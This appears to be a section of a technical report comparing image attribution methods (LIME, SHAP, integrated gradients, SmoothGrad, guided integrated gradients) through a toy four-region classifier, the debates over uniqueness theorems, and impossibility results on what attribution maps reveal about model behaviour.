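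The paper's image experiment used a small network trained on MNIST handwritten digits. For images the network classified as 8, Lundberg and Lee removed the 20% of pixels whose removal, according to each method, would do most to turn the prediction into a 3. They measured the change in log odds between the two classes on 20 random images. KernelSHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples per explanation, and LIME scored single pixels instead of superpixels. The methods closer to Shapley values chose pixels that shifted the prediction more. The experiment tests the classifier's behaviour directly, but it covers only one pair of digits and 20 images. The submitted version left out LIME, which Lundberg and Lee added after the reviewer objected.

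### The dispute over uniqueness

The 2017 theorem is false as stated. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample that adapts easily to the toy classifier. If we add the regions in the order a, b, c, d for every model and credit each region with what it adds, region a gets 0.20, c gets 0.60, and b and d get 0. These attributions satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but they are not the Shapley values.

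They lack symmetry, which requires equal attributions for two regions that have the same effect in every coalition. Lundberg and Lee had argued that consistency implies symmetry. Van Batenburg shows that their proof fails because it swaps two features in a way that presupposes symmetry. He then proves a corrected theorem that lists symmetry as a separate property. This correction does little to weaken the case for SHAP, since hardly anyone would want b and c to get different attributions.

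Even the corrected theorem takes the scores v(S) as given, and these depend on what replaces the hidden regions. Suppose a blurred fill for region b keeps half of its evidence, so that b has the value 0.5 when hidden. The full image still scores 0.90 and the baseline 0.10, but the Shapley values are now 0.45, 0.10, 0.25 and 0. Region b's attribution has halved although the photograph and the classifier are the same, and each set of values is the unique set of Shapley values for its scores.

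Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless as an argument for SHAP. They demonstrate this with a linear model of diabetes progression that uses only three of its ten features. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over cases that share the visible features. When Sundararajan and Najmi calculated this from the training data, the seven unused features received non-zero attributions. With a fixed baseline, all seven received zero. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, also found that the choice between explaining a model's probability, its log odds or its final decision can change the sign of an attribution and which feature ranks highest.

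In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), including Lundberg and Lee, concede that machine learning models are not coalitional games by default and that SHAP's uniqueness depends on the game someone defines. They separate the choice of how to remove a feature from the choice of how to estimate the resulting Shapley values, and sort 24 algorithms by these two choices. They also acknowledge that a baseline can be somewhat arbitrary and that a neutral one may not exist.

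Sundararajan and Najmi also restore uniqueness by proving that, for a fixed baseline, Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy a longer list of properties stated directly in terms of the model. This result covers KernelSHAP with a single fill colour. But they prove a similar theorem for integrated gradients with one property replaced, so the unique answer depends on which properties the user requires. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with inputs 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, Shapley values divide the output of 216 into 170 and 46, while integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36.

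Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question whether those properties suit the purpose. One of the classical conditions is additivity, which requires the attributions for the sum of two games to equal the sum of their separate attributions. They cite game theorists who regard this condition as mathematically convenient but less innocuous than the others. Lundberg and Lee's theorem assumes consistency instead of additivity, but the resulting values are still additive.

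Additivity suits models that add up separate effects. For a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero, Kumar and colleagues show that every input gets the same Shapley value, even if one is far larger than the rest. They also object that a Shapley value need not correspond to the effect of any particular change. In the toy classifier, b has a Shapley value of 0.20, but revealing it adds either 0 or 0.60. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some true-or-false functions, features that appear in no irreducible rule for the prediction can receive larger Shapley values than features that appear in one.

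The objection about averaging would apply even if everyone agreed on the baseline and computed the values exactly, so Chen and colleagues' distinction between removal and estimation doesn't answer it. A purely additive classifier whose score is 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2c has the same SHAP map as the toy classifier. Both score 0.90 on the full image and 0.10 on the baseline, and both have Shapley values of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0. But hiding region b lowers the additive classifier's score to 0.70 and the toy classifier's to 0.30.

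## How integrated gradients scores pixels

Integrated gradients fades in the whole photograph from the baseline instead of hiding regions. It adds up the gradients along the way, which gives every pixel its own attribution.

### Axioms instead of experiments

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients after concluding that they could not determine by experiment which attribution method to trust. One common experiment alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the class score drops. Another measures how much of the attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. A poor result may occur because the altered image is out-of-distribution, because the network relies on the background, or because the attribution method misrepresents a network that works well. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an experiment that separated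 these causes.

Sundararajan and colleagues looked for a method that satisfied a set of axioms, meaning properties that any sensible attribution method should have. This approach makes sense when nobody knows what the network relies on. The case for it is weaker when researchers have planted a flaw themselves, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the snow, because they then know what a faithful map should highlight. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't show that a particular map is right. Sundararajan and colleagues claim only that the axioms exclude errors that come from the attribution method itself.

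### Where the plain gradient fails

For a classifier that is a weighted sum of pixels, practitioners multiply each weight by the pixel's value to find what the pixel contributes. The obvious extension to a deep network uses gradients in place of the weights. Sundararajan and colleagues show why this fails with a network that has a single input,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

ReLU, a very common nonlinear function in image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

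An image network's score can flatten out in the same way once the image contains more than enough evidence for a class. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a fireboat where the gradients highlight irrelevant parts of the image. They raise a similar objection to LIME, because its altered images may not differ enough from the original to leave the flat part of the curve.

### From the baseline to the photograph

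Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the gradient over the whole way from the baseline x′ to the image x. The attribution of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes from the baseline to the photograph. At α = 0.5, every pixel is halfway between its baseline value and its final value. The integral is the average gradient of the class score F with respect to pixel i over all these images, and the factor in front is the pixel's total change. For the one-input network with a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 2, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's total change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in output.

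If the classifier is a weighted sum, the gradient is the same everywhere, so each pixel's attribution is its weight times its difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, the two-by-two "cat" classifier therefore gets attributions of 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, the same as LIME and SHAP give.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced images,

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m.

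Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline, and to take more steps if they don't. For the toy classifier, the attributions should add up to 0.80, and they add up to 0.86 with 20 steps and 0.82 with 50. The check can detect a poor approximation of the integral but not an unfaithful map, because any number of different maps have the same total.

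Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The attributions were concentrated on a few spots in the retina that appeared to be lesions. They were negative inside each lesion and positive around its edge, from which the researchers infer that the network focuses on the boundary. They also tested a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms had identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, which led the researchers to an error in the architecture: the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. This is better evidence that the method is useful than a map that merely looks right, because nobody had planted the flaw and the researchers confirmed it by examining the architecture.

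### The axioms

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the image and the baseline differ in only one pixel and have different scores, that pixel has a non-zero attribution. |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A pixel that never affects the score has an attribution of zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input have the same attributions. |
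| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two pixels never changes the score, and they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they have equal attributions. |

Completeness follows from calculus. Over a very short stretch of the path, the score changes by the sum of every pixel's gradient times the small change in that pixel's value. Adding up these products over the whole path gives the total change in score. Integrated gradients adds up the same products separately for each pixel, so the pixels' attributions sum to that total.

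Implementation invariance holds because a gradient depends on the function and not on how someone has wired the network. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation lack this property. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks,

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The two networks give the same output for every input. For inputs of 3 and 1, both output 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to the first input and −0.5 to the second in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for one network but 2 and −1 for the other. Two training runs could produce different versions of the same function, and a DeepLIFT user would then get different explanations of identical behaviour.

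### The claim of uniqueness

The formula comes from economics, where a cost-sharing problem asks how to divide a project's cost among participants with different demands. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1974 that amounts to raising all demands from zero in proportion and charging each participant for the extra cost their own demand adds at every point along the way. Integrated gradients applies this rule with pixels as the participants and the class score as the cost.

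Sundararajan and colleagues used this connection to argue that their method is close to inevitable. They started from path methods, which can follow any path from the baseline to the image and credit each pixel with the change in score caused by changes in its own value along the way. Citing a cost-sharing theorem by Eric Friedman, they claimed that only path methods satisfy sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, linearity and completeness. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths can also satisfy the axioms. The Shapley value is such an average, taken over every path that changes one pixel at a time.

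In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed that the claim about path methods is false. Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that shares of a cost are never negative. A class score isn't restricted in this way, since brightening a pixel can lower it. In cost sharing, requiring that shares not be negative rules out paths that double back. Without that requirement, such paths satisfy all four axioms but can give absurd results.

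For instance, suppose a classifier's score is xy, where x and y are pixel values that both go from 0 to 1. A route could raise x to 1, then y to 1, then lower x to 0 and y to 0, before taking the straight line to the image. The loop adds 1 to y's attribution and subtracts 1 from x's. The straight line adds 0.5 to each. The totals are −0.5 for x and 1.5 for y, which add up to 1 as completeness requires. But x has a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the score.

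The claim about symmetry fails as well. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) points out that the axiom applies only when two pixels have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline. A method can follow the straight line in those cases and any other path in the rest, and still satisfy the axiom. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines because of it.

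Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result about paths by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the score never falls as any pixel moves from its baseline value towards its value in the image, no pixel may have a negative attribution. This excludes the path with the loop. Together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b), the axiom leaves only methods that average over paths that never double back. It also closes the same gap in Sundararajan and Najmi's similar theorem for integrated gradients.

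In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) then proved several results that single out integrated gradients. One restores the claim about symmetry by adding affine scale invariance, which requires that attributions not depend on units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. Among methods that use a single path without doubling back, only integrated gradients has both properties. Another relies on proportionality, which requires each attribution to be proportional to its input when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. This is why integrated gradients divides the 216 points of (5 + 1)³ into 180 and 36. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for dividing costs than for explaining a classifier.

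These theorems give integrated gradients theoretical support, but they don't prove it is the correct method. Shapley values also satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and non-decreasing positivity, so choosing between the two depends on the remaining axioms, which a user may have no strong view about. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist.

### The four-region example under three methods

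In the toy classifier, fading in the image from an all-zero baseline gives all four regions the same value t at every stage. The gradient of the score f = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6a²bc for region a is 0.2 + 1.2abc, or 0.2 + 1.2t³ along the path. The average of t³ between 0 and 1 is 1/4, so region a gets 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.50. The gradient for b is 0.6a²c, or 0.6t³, so b and c each get 0.15, and d gets 0 because it does not appear in f.

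| | LIME, equal weights | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| c | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

All three methods assign region a the 0.20 it adds by itself and assign nothing to d. They differ only in how they divide the 0.60 that a, b and c add together. LIME averages over all combinations of regions and gives a, b and c a quarter each, so their shares total only 0.45. SHAP averages over all orders and gives each of the three a third.

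Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, when the baseline is zero, integrated gradients divides a product of powers among its inputs in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. For a²bc, integrated gradients gives half to a and a quarter each to b and c. In their example, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both inputs equal to 2, integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the output, and the Shapley value gives it half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the equal division naive, since x₁ enters the multiplication a hundred times.

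The exponent doesn't affect LIME or SHAP because they use only scores with each region either hidden or fully shown, while integrated gradients also depends on how the score changes between those two states. If the formula had a instead of a², LIME's and SHAP's attributions would stay the same, but those from integrated gradients would become 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0, matching SHAP's. LIME and integrated gradients both give region b 0.15, but this is a coincidence.

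Whether the curvature should count depends on what the user wants to know. If the exponent of a were 10 instead of 2, integrated gradients would give region a 0.70 and regions b and c 0.05 each. Hiding region b would still lower the score from 0.90 to 0.30, as before. The lower attribution for b reflects the classifier's response to faded photographs, which a user who cares only about ordinary photographs may not want to include. But pixels do vary in brightness, and a method that tries only two values for each can miss much of what the classifier does. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two approaches on the function min(x₁, x₂), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller input along the whole path from the baseline, while Shapley values give half to each. They call it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer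 over the other.

### Why the maps look speckled

On real photographs, maps of single pixels often have scattered bright dots, including many on the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced this to gradients that change abruptly between nearly identical images. They moved from a photograph to a copy with imperceptible noise added. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel's red, green and blue values swung widely. In a ReLU network, the gradient can change suddenly whenever a unit crosses the threshold that switches it on or off. According to *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), gradients in standard networks also look more like white noise as the number of layers grows, although residual networks, in which connections skip over some layers, greatly reduce the effect.

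Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) found in *Guided Integrated Gradients* that averaging along a path often doesn't remove such noise, because the gradients at different points tend to be similar and so don't cancel. In one of their examples, the score hardly changes after the photograph has faded in by 30%, but the gradients remain large for the rest of the path. Completeness doesn't prevent the noise, since large positive attributions on some background pixels can offset large negative ones on others.

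SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, makes a map of each copy and averages the maps. It works with plain gradients and with integrated gradients. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of about 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye on 200 images, which tests how plausible the maps look. They acknowledge this limitation, call their explanation of the speckle a conjecture, and allow that scattered pixels could really be central to the network's decision. If so, smoothing would make a map less faithful. *AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range, beyond black or white, and that these impossible images leave noise of their own in the average.

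Guided integrated gradients changes the path instead. At each step, it moves only the 10% of pixels with the smallest gradients among those that have not yet reached their final values. Pixels that strongly affect the score move last, so the path tends to avoid images where irrelevant pixels have large gradients. Kapishnikov and colleagues show that the method keeps completeness, both forms of sensitivity, implementation invariance and a version of symmetry that considers one classifier at a time. They leave additivity, a part of linearity, for further study. The path depends on the classifier, so the sum of two classifiers generally has a different path from either one.

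The toy classifier shows a possible drawback of this. At the baseline, the gradient is 0.2 for region a and 0 for the others, so b, c and d fade in first. They add nothing to the score while a is hidden. Region a then fades in alone and receives the entire 0.80. Regions b and c receive zero, even though hiding either lowers the score by 0.60, so a cleaner map does not necessarily divide the score more fairly. Kapishnikov and colleagues also offer a version whose path returns to the straight line at regular points, called anchors, which keeps the result closer to ordinary integrated gradients.

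Researchers compared the maps with objects that people had marked in photographs, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Map | ImageNet photographs, Inception network | Retina images |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector, which ignores the network | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |
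| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.773 | 0.637 |

On ordinary photographs, both remedies bring the maps closer to the marked objects. On retina images, SmoothGrad and the guided path without anchors do worse than an edge detector. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that smoothing works poorly on these images, where the relevant spots are small and sparse. The comparison measures whether a map covers the object, but a map can be faithful to the model without covering it.

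The problem remains open in 2026. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) fades in the dominant structure of the image before the fine detail, and *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives less weight to gradients near the baseline. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) note that a change too small to see can drastically alter the map while the prediction stays the same. This fits a theorem by Lundstrom and colleagues that, for networks with ReLU units, there may be no fixed limit on how much the integrated gradients map changes relative to a change in the image.

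### A common account of the methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods, including all three discussed here, each fit a weighted sum to the classifier over a set of altered images. Their general explanation for why the methods disagree is that they differ in how they alter the image and in what the sum has to match.

| Method | Alterations | What the weighted sum has to match |
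|---|---|---|
| LIME | hidden regions, weighted by an exponential kernel | scores |
| KernelSHAP | hidden regions, weighted by the Shapley kernel | scores |
| Integrated gradients | the whole image faded by a random amount | gradients |
| SmoothGrad | random noise on every pixel | gradients |
| Plain gradient | the same noise, shrinking towards zero | gradients |

The mean of a set of numbers is the number with the smallest average squared distance to them. If a weighted sum matches the classifier's gradients as closely as possible in this sense over many altered images, each pixel's weight is therefore its average gradient. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad both compute this average, and integrated gradients then multiplies it by the pixel's change from the baseline.

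Han and colleagues also prove that, unless the classifier is itself a weighted sum, any weighted sum that fits it well on one set of altered images fits it badly on another. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem. With the toy classifier, for instance, LIME and integrated gradients both give correctly computed numbers, but each fits better on different images. Over the 16 combinations of hidden and shown regions, LIME's sum has a typical error of 0.15 (the root of the average squared error), while a sum that starts from the baseline score and uses the attributions from integrated gradients has an error of 0.28. On the faded images, the slopes from integrated gradients are closer than LIME's to the classifier's gradients.

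In experiments by Han and colleagues, which method did best depended largely on how the test altered the features. They used tabular data on life expectancy and home loans, not images, and altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did best when those features were set to zero, but SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when random noise was added instead.

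Their advice on choosing a method is less convincing. They propose that if the classifier is a weighted sum, an explanation should return its weights. For continuous inputs such as pixel values, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient do this, while LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients return each weight times its input and so fail the test. Both answers are correct, because the weights measure sensitivity and the products measure contributions. The test therefore only selects methods that measure sensitivity.

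*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single explanation, such as one attribution map, reveals nothing definite about a classifier unless the classifier is known to be simple or the explanation is known to stay stable for similar inputs. Deep image networks are not simple, and Lundstrom and colleagues found that integrated gradients can't be assumed to be stable on ReLU networks.

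## Why sceptics doubt that attributions reveal model behaviour

In the four-region example, hiding region b alone lowers the class score by 0.60, from 0.90 to 0.30. SHAP gives b an attribution of 0.20, and LIME and integrated gradients each give it 0.15. Anyone who interpreted these attributions as the effect of hiding b would underestimate that effect by a factor of three or four.

### Sharing credit and predicting a change

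The attributions are calculated correctly, but they measure something different from the effect of hiding a region. SHAP and integrated gradients divide the 0.80-point difference between the baseline and the full image among the regions, and LIME fits weights that also spread the joint effect over a, b and c. The effects of hiding each region alone add up to 2.00, because those of a, b and c each include the whole joint effect. Attributions that satisfy completeness must add up to 0.80, so they cannot all equal these effects.

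*Aumann-SHAP* (2026), a paper on interactions between features, distinguishes attribution from counterfactual explanation, which looks for changes to the input that would alter the output.

Adding up the attributions of several regions doesn't reliably predict the effect of hiding them together either.

| Regions hidden | Actual fall in score | Sum of LIME weights | Sum of SHAP values | Sum of integrated gradients |
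|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| b and c | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| a | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| a, b and c | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Experts can blur the distinction too. Sarpong and Commey describe a common version of the Shapley value as what would happen if someone set a feature to its baseline value. But hiding region b never lowers the score by 0.20, its Shapley value.

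A different baseline can close the gap. Suppose the baseline is the photograph with only b hidden. Integrated gradients then fades in b while the other regions stay fully visible, the score rises from 0.30 to 0.90, and b gets the whole 0.60. SHAP and LIME give b the same number. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves a similar result for medical images. If the baseline is a perfect counterfactual, which differs from the patient's image only in the signs of disease, integrated gradients gives non-zero attributions only to those signs. According to the paper, a perfect counterfactual is usually unavailable or hard to compute, but the paper also proves that a close approximation gives attributions close to the ideal ones. In the toy case, however, the map only shows what a user could learn by running the classifier twice, with and without b.

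### The impossibility theorem

A user cannot work out the effect of a change from SHAP or integrated gradients attributions, because different classifiers can produce the same map. The toy classifier has the same SHAP map as the additive classifier 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2c, and the same integrated gradients map as the additive classifier 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.15b + 0.15c.

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind, which covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. For models that add up a separate function of each pixel, linearity means that a pixel's attribution depends only on that pixel's own function.

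They treat the use of a map as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know, for example, whether brightening a pixel slightly would raise the class score or lower it, and applies some rule that turns the attributions into a verdict. The rule's sensitivity is its probability of answering "raises" when that is true, and its specificity is its probability of answering "lowers" when that is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit the hypothesis. A user who ignores the map and tosses a fair coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. With a biased coin they might be 0.8 and 0.2, but they always add up to 1. The theorem states that with a complete and linear method,

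sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

whatever rule the user applies. In the worst case, then, the map is no better than a coin.

A pixel's attribution may not show whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the classifier's score. Suppose an image has a single pixel whose brightness x is 0 in the baseline and 0.8 in the image, and compare a linear classifier, 0.2x, with a curved one, x(1 − x). Both score 0 on the baseline and 0.16 on the image, so any complete method, meaning one whose attributions sum to the difference between those scores, gives the pixel 0.16 in both cases. But at x = 0.8 the gradient is 0.2 for the linear classifier and −0.6 for the curved one, so a little more brightness raises the first score and lowers the second. If a rule uses only the attribution and answers "raises" with probability p when it is 0.16, the rule is right with probability p for the linear classifier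 and 1 − p for the curved one, so its average accuracy across the two is 50%, the same as guessing at random.

For images with many pixels, the proof adds up functions of single pixels and uses linearity to treat each pixel separately. Whatever the model does near the image, one can bend its function somewhere between there and the baseline until the attributions take the required values. The proof therefore requires that the baseline lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models include the bent functions. Neural networks easily meet the second condition, but weighted sums do not because they are always linear. For weighted sums, an attribution does reveal how the score responds to a pixel.

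Interactions between regions caused the failure in the four-region example, but they can't explain the one-pixel failure, which involves only one input. The pixel's attribution misleads because it depends on the whole distance from the baseline to the pixel's actual value, while the user's question concerns only the part closest to the actual value. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the same reasoning to recognising spurious features and to recourse (finding a change to the input that would lead to a better outcome).

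The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients but not LIME, which is neither complete nor linear, as an appendix to the preprint, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), shows. This is not evidence that LIME does better. A classifier with the score −0.05 + 0.35a + 0.15b + 0.15c has the same LIME weights as the toy classifier, yet hiding b lowers its score by only 0.15. Only LIME's measure of fit, R², would distinguish the two, since it is 1.00 for the additive classifier and 0.65 for the toy one.

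Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often maps mislead in practice. On simple polynomials, the attributions had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. The curved classifier above is an example, since its pixel has a positive attribution and a negative gradient at every brightness between 0.5 and 1. They then tested attribution methods on models trained on five tabular and three image datasets. On the image datasets, every method did about as well as random guessing. The failures therefore also occur in trained models, although three image datasets and a few kinds of question are not enough to establish how maps perform on every image network.

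### How much a map rules out

The worst case may be too harsh a standard, because users usually know something about the classifier before they see a map. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* includes this knowledge in its definition of an informative explanation. The definition starts with the set of all functions the user considers possible and keeps those that give the observed score for the image. It then keeps only those that would also produce the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step makes the set less complex.

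The measure of complexity is how well functions in the set can fit random labels. For n randomly drawn inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each with a label σᵢ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the Rademacher complexity of a set F is

R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where E is the average over the random inputs and labels. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since no single function need reach it.) A set that can fit almost any labels has a high complexity, and knowing that a model belongs to it says little about the model's behaviour. The definition also exposes a weakness in faithfulness as a standard. A program that returns the class score as its own explanation is perfectly faithful, but it rules out nothing that the user had not already ruled out.

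A user who knows that the classifier is a weighted sum can work it out from the score and the gradient. If the function may also have tiny, steep wiggles around the weighted sum, the gradient becomes uninformative, because it may describe only a wiggle. SHAP is uninformative when the classifier could be any decision tree, a model that asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, but it is informative when the tree's depth is limited enough. Bilodeau and colleagues show that an attribution map fails to reveal how some models behave. The results on uninformative gradients apply to every function in the sets they cover, but they assume a user who knows very little. They also concern tabular data, and the paper leaves images for future work.

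Defenders can reply that training does not produce arbitrary functions, and Bilodeau and colleagues allow that real networks may behave better than the worst case. Gradients are informative for functions with low gradients and low curvature. But a user has to know that a particular network has these properties, and the abrupt gradient changes that Smilkov and colleagues found in an image network resemble the wiggles.

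*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, derives a conflict from a different source, namely features that carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring pixels often do. Equally accurate models may rank such features in opposite orders. When they do, a single ranking that orders every pair of features must be unfaithful to some of the models. The core proof takes four lines, and software has checked it. The result limits what one ranking can show about a group of similar models, but a particular network may still have a faithful ranking.

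### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin objects to all post hoc explanations, meaning those constructed afterwards for a model too complicated to understand. Such an explanation must differ from the model somewhere, or it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user who doesn't know which ones has reason to doubt both the explanation and the model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports that later work in complexity theory supports part of this argument. For most non-trivial models, it is computationally intractable to find an explanation that people can understand and that reproduces the predictions faithfully.

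Rudin argues that an explanation can misdescribe how a model works even if it closely matches the model's predictions. Her example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after release from jail or prison. Most such models use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. But these features correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that wrongly says the model uses race could still reproduce many of its predictions. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can understand directly.

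An explanation can match a classifier's predictions while relying on different features, a problem the methods in this report partly avoid. If every wolf in a set of photographs stands on snow, an explanation fitted to those photographs could credit the animal when the classifier uses the snow. LIME and KernelSHAP break this correlation by hiding the wolf and the snow separately, but this means they test the classifier on out-of-distribution images.

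Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is also too strong if it covers every partial description. "Hiding b lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.30" is true of the toy classifier, although it leaves out most of the formula. Her argument is stronger against explanations that people use in place of the model, as when someone uses SHAP values to predict the score with b hidden.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) draws on the philosophy of science to answer the critics. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and people rely on experts whose stated reasons may not match how they reached their judgements. An approximate explanation can likewise give doctors a functional understanding of a system, for instance by helping them predict how its output would change with its input. The paper cites user studies in which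 explanations had such benefits. This is a fair answer to the demand for a perfect copy of the model, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot guarantee that users can predict how the output changes. The defence therefore depends on evidence about particular models, users and tasks, which the comparison with science cannot supply.

### Where the model looks and what it uses there

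An attribution map can identify the right pixels without showing how the classifier uses them. *CRAFT* (2022) describes heat maps as showing where a model looks but not what it sees there. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), a bird classifier's heat maps are almost identical across species because they usually highlight the head or upper body. Feather colour, feather texture and head shape all occupy the same pixels, so a classifier that uses colour and one that uses shape could have the same map. Only the one that uses colour would be likely to fail on a black-and-white photograph.

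Hiding the head removes its colour, texture and shape all at once, so a map can be right about the region without showing which of these the model used. Better estimates of the attributions wouldn't solve this, nor would scoring single pixels instead of superpixels. The objection is also independent of the impossibility theorem, because it would hold even if every attribution equalled the effect of hiding its region.

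Several newer methods therefore score concepts, such as "spotted" or "striped", as well as locations. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) examines a photograph of an ox that a network classified as a dalmatian. A heat map over the animal would not explain the mistake, but the method attributes more than half of the dalmatian logit to the concept "spotted". This more specific explanation can be tested by removing the spots and running the network again. Until somebody does so, the figure has the same limitation as region b's 0.20. It is a share of the credit, calculated with a generalised form of integrated gradients, and need not equal the drop in the logit without the spots. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) still calls the missing "what" a fundamental problem of heat maps, and its own method applies attribution to a hidden layer instead of the pixels.

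### Testing the change directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users state exactly what they want to know and then query the model. To find the effect of hiding region b, a user can hide it and compare the model's scores before and after. For broader questions about how a model responds near an image, Bilodeau and colleagues evaluate it repeatedly on altered inputs, which takes about 20,000 evaluations for ten pixels. This simple approach can outperform elaborate attribution methods because it measures the quantity in question. The user must still choose what replaces a hidden region, and the altered image may still be out-of-distribution.

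Direct testing becomes impractical when the user has no particular question. For a photograph with 60 superpixels, hiding each one alone takes 60 altered images and hiding every pair takes 1,770, but there are 2⁶⁰ combinations in all. The user has to choose which ones to try, and can use an attribution map to find candidates. Oh defends post hoc methods on these grounds, as sources of falsifiable hypotheses that researchers must then test. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients in this way to find the fault in their molecule network. If researchers test every candidate, a false lead only wastes time. A region that the map wrongly leaves dark is a more serious problem, because nobody may think to test it.

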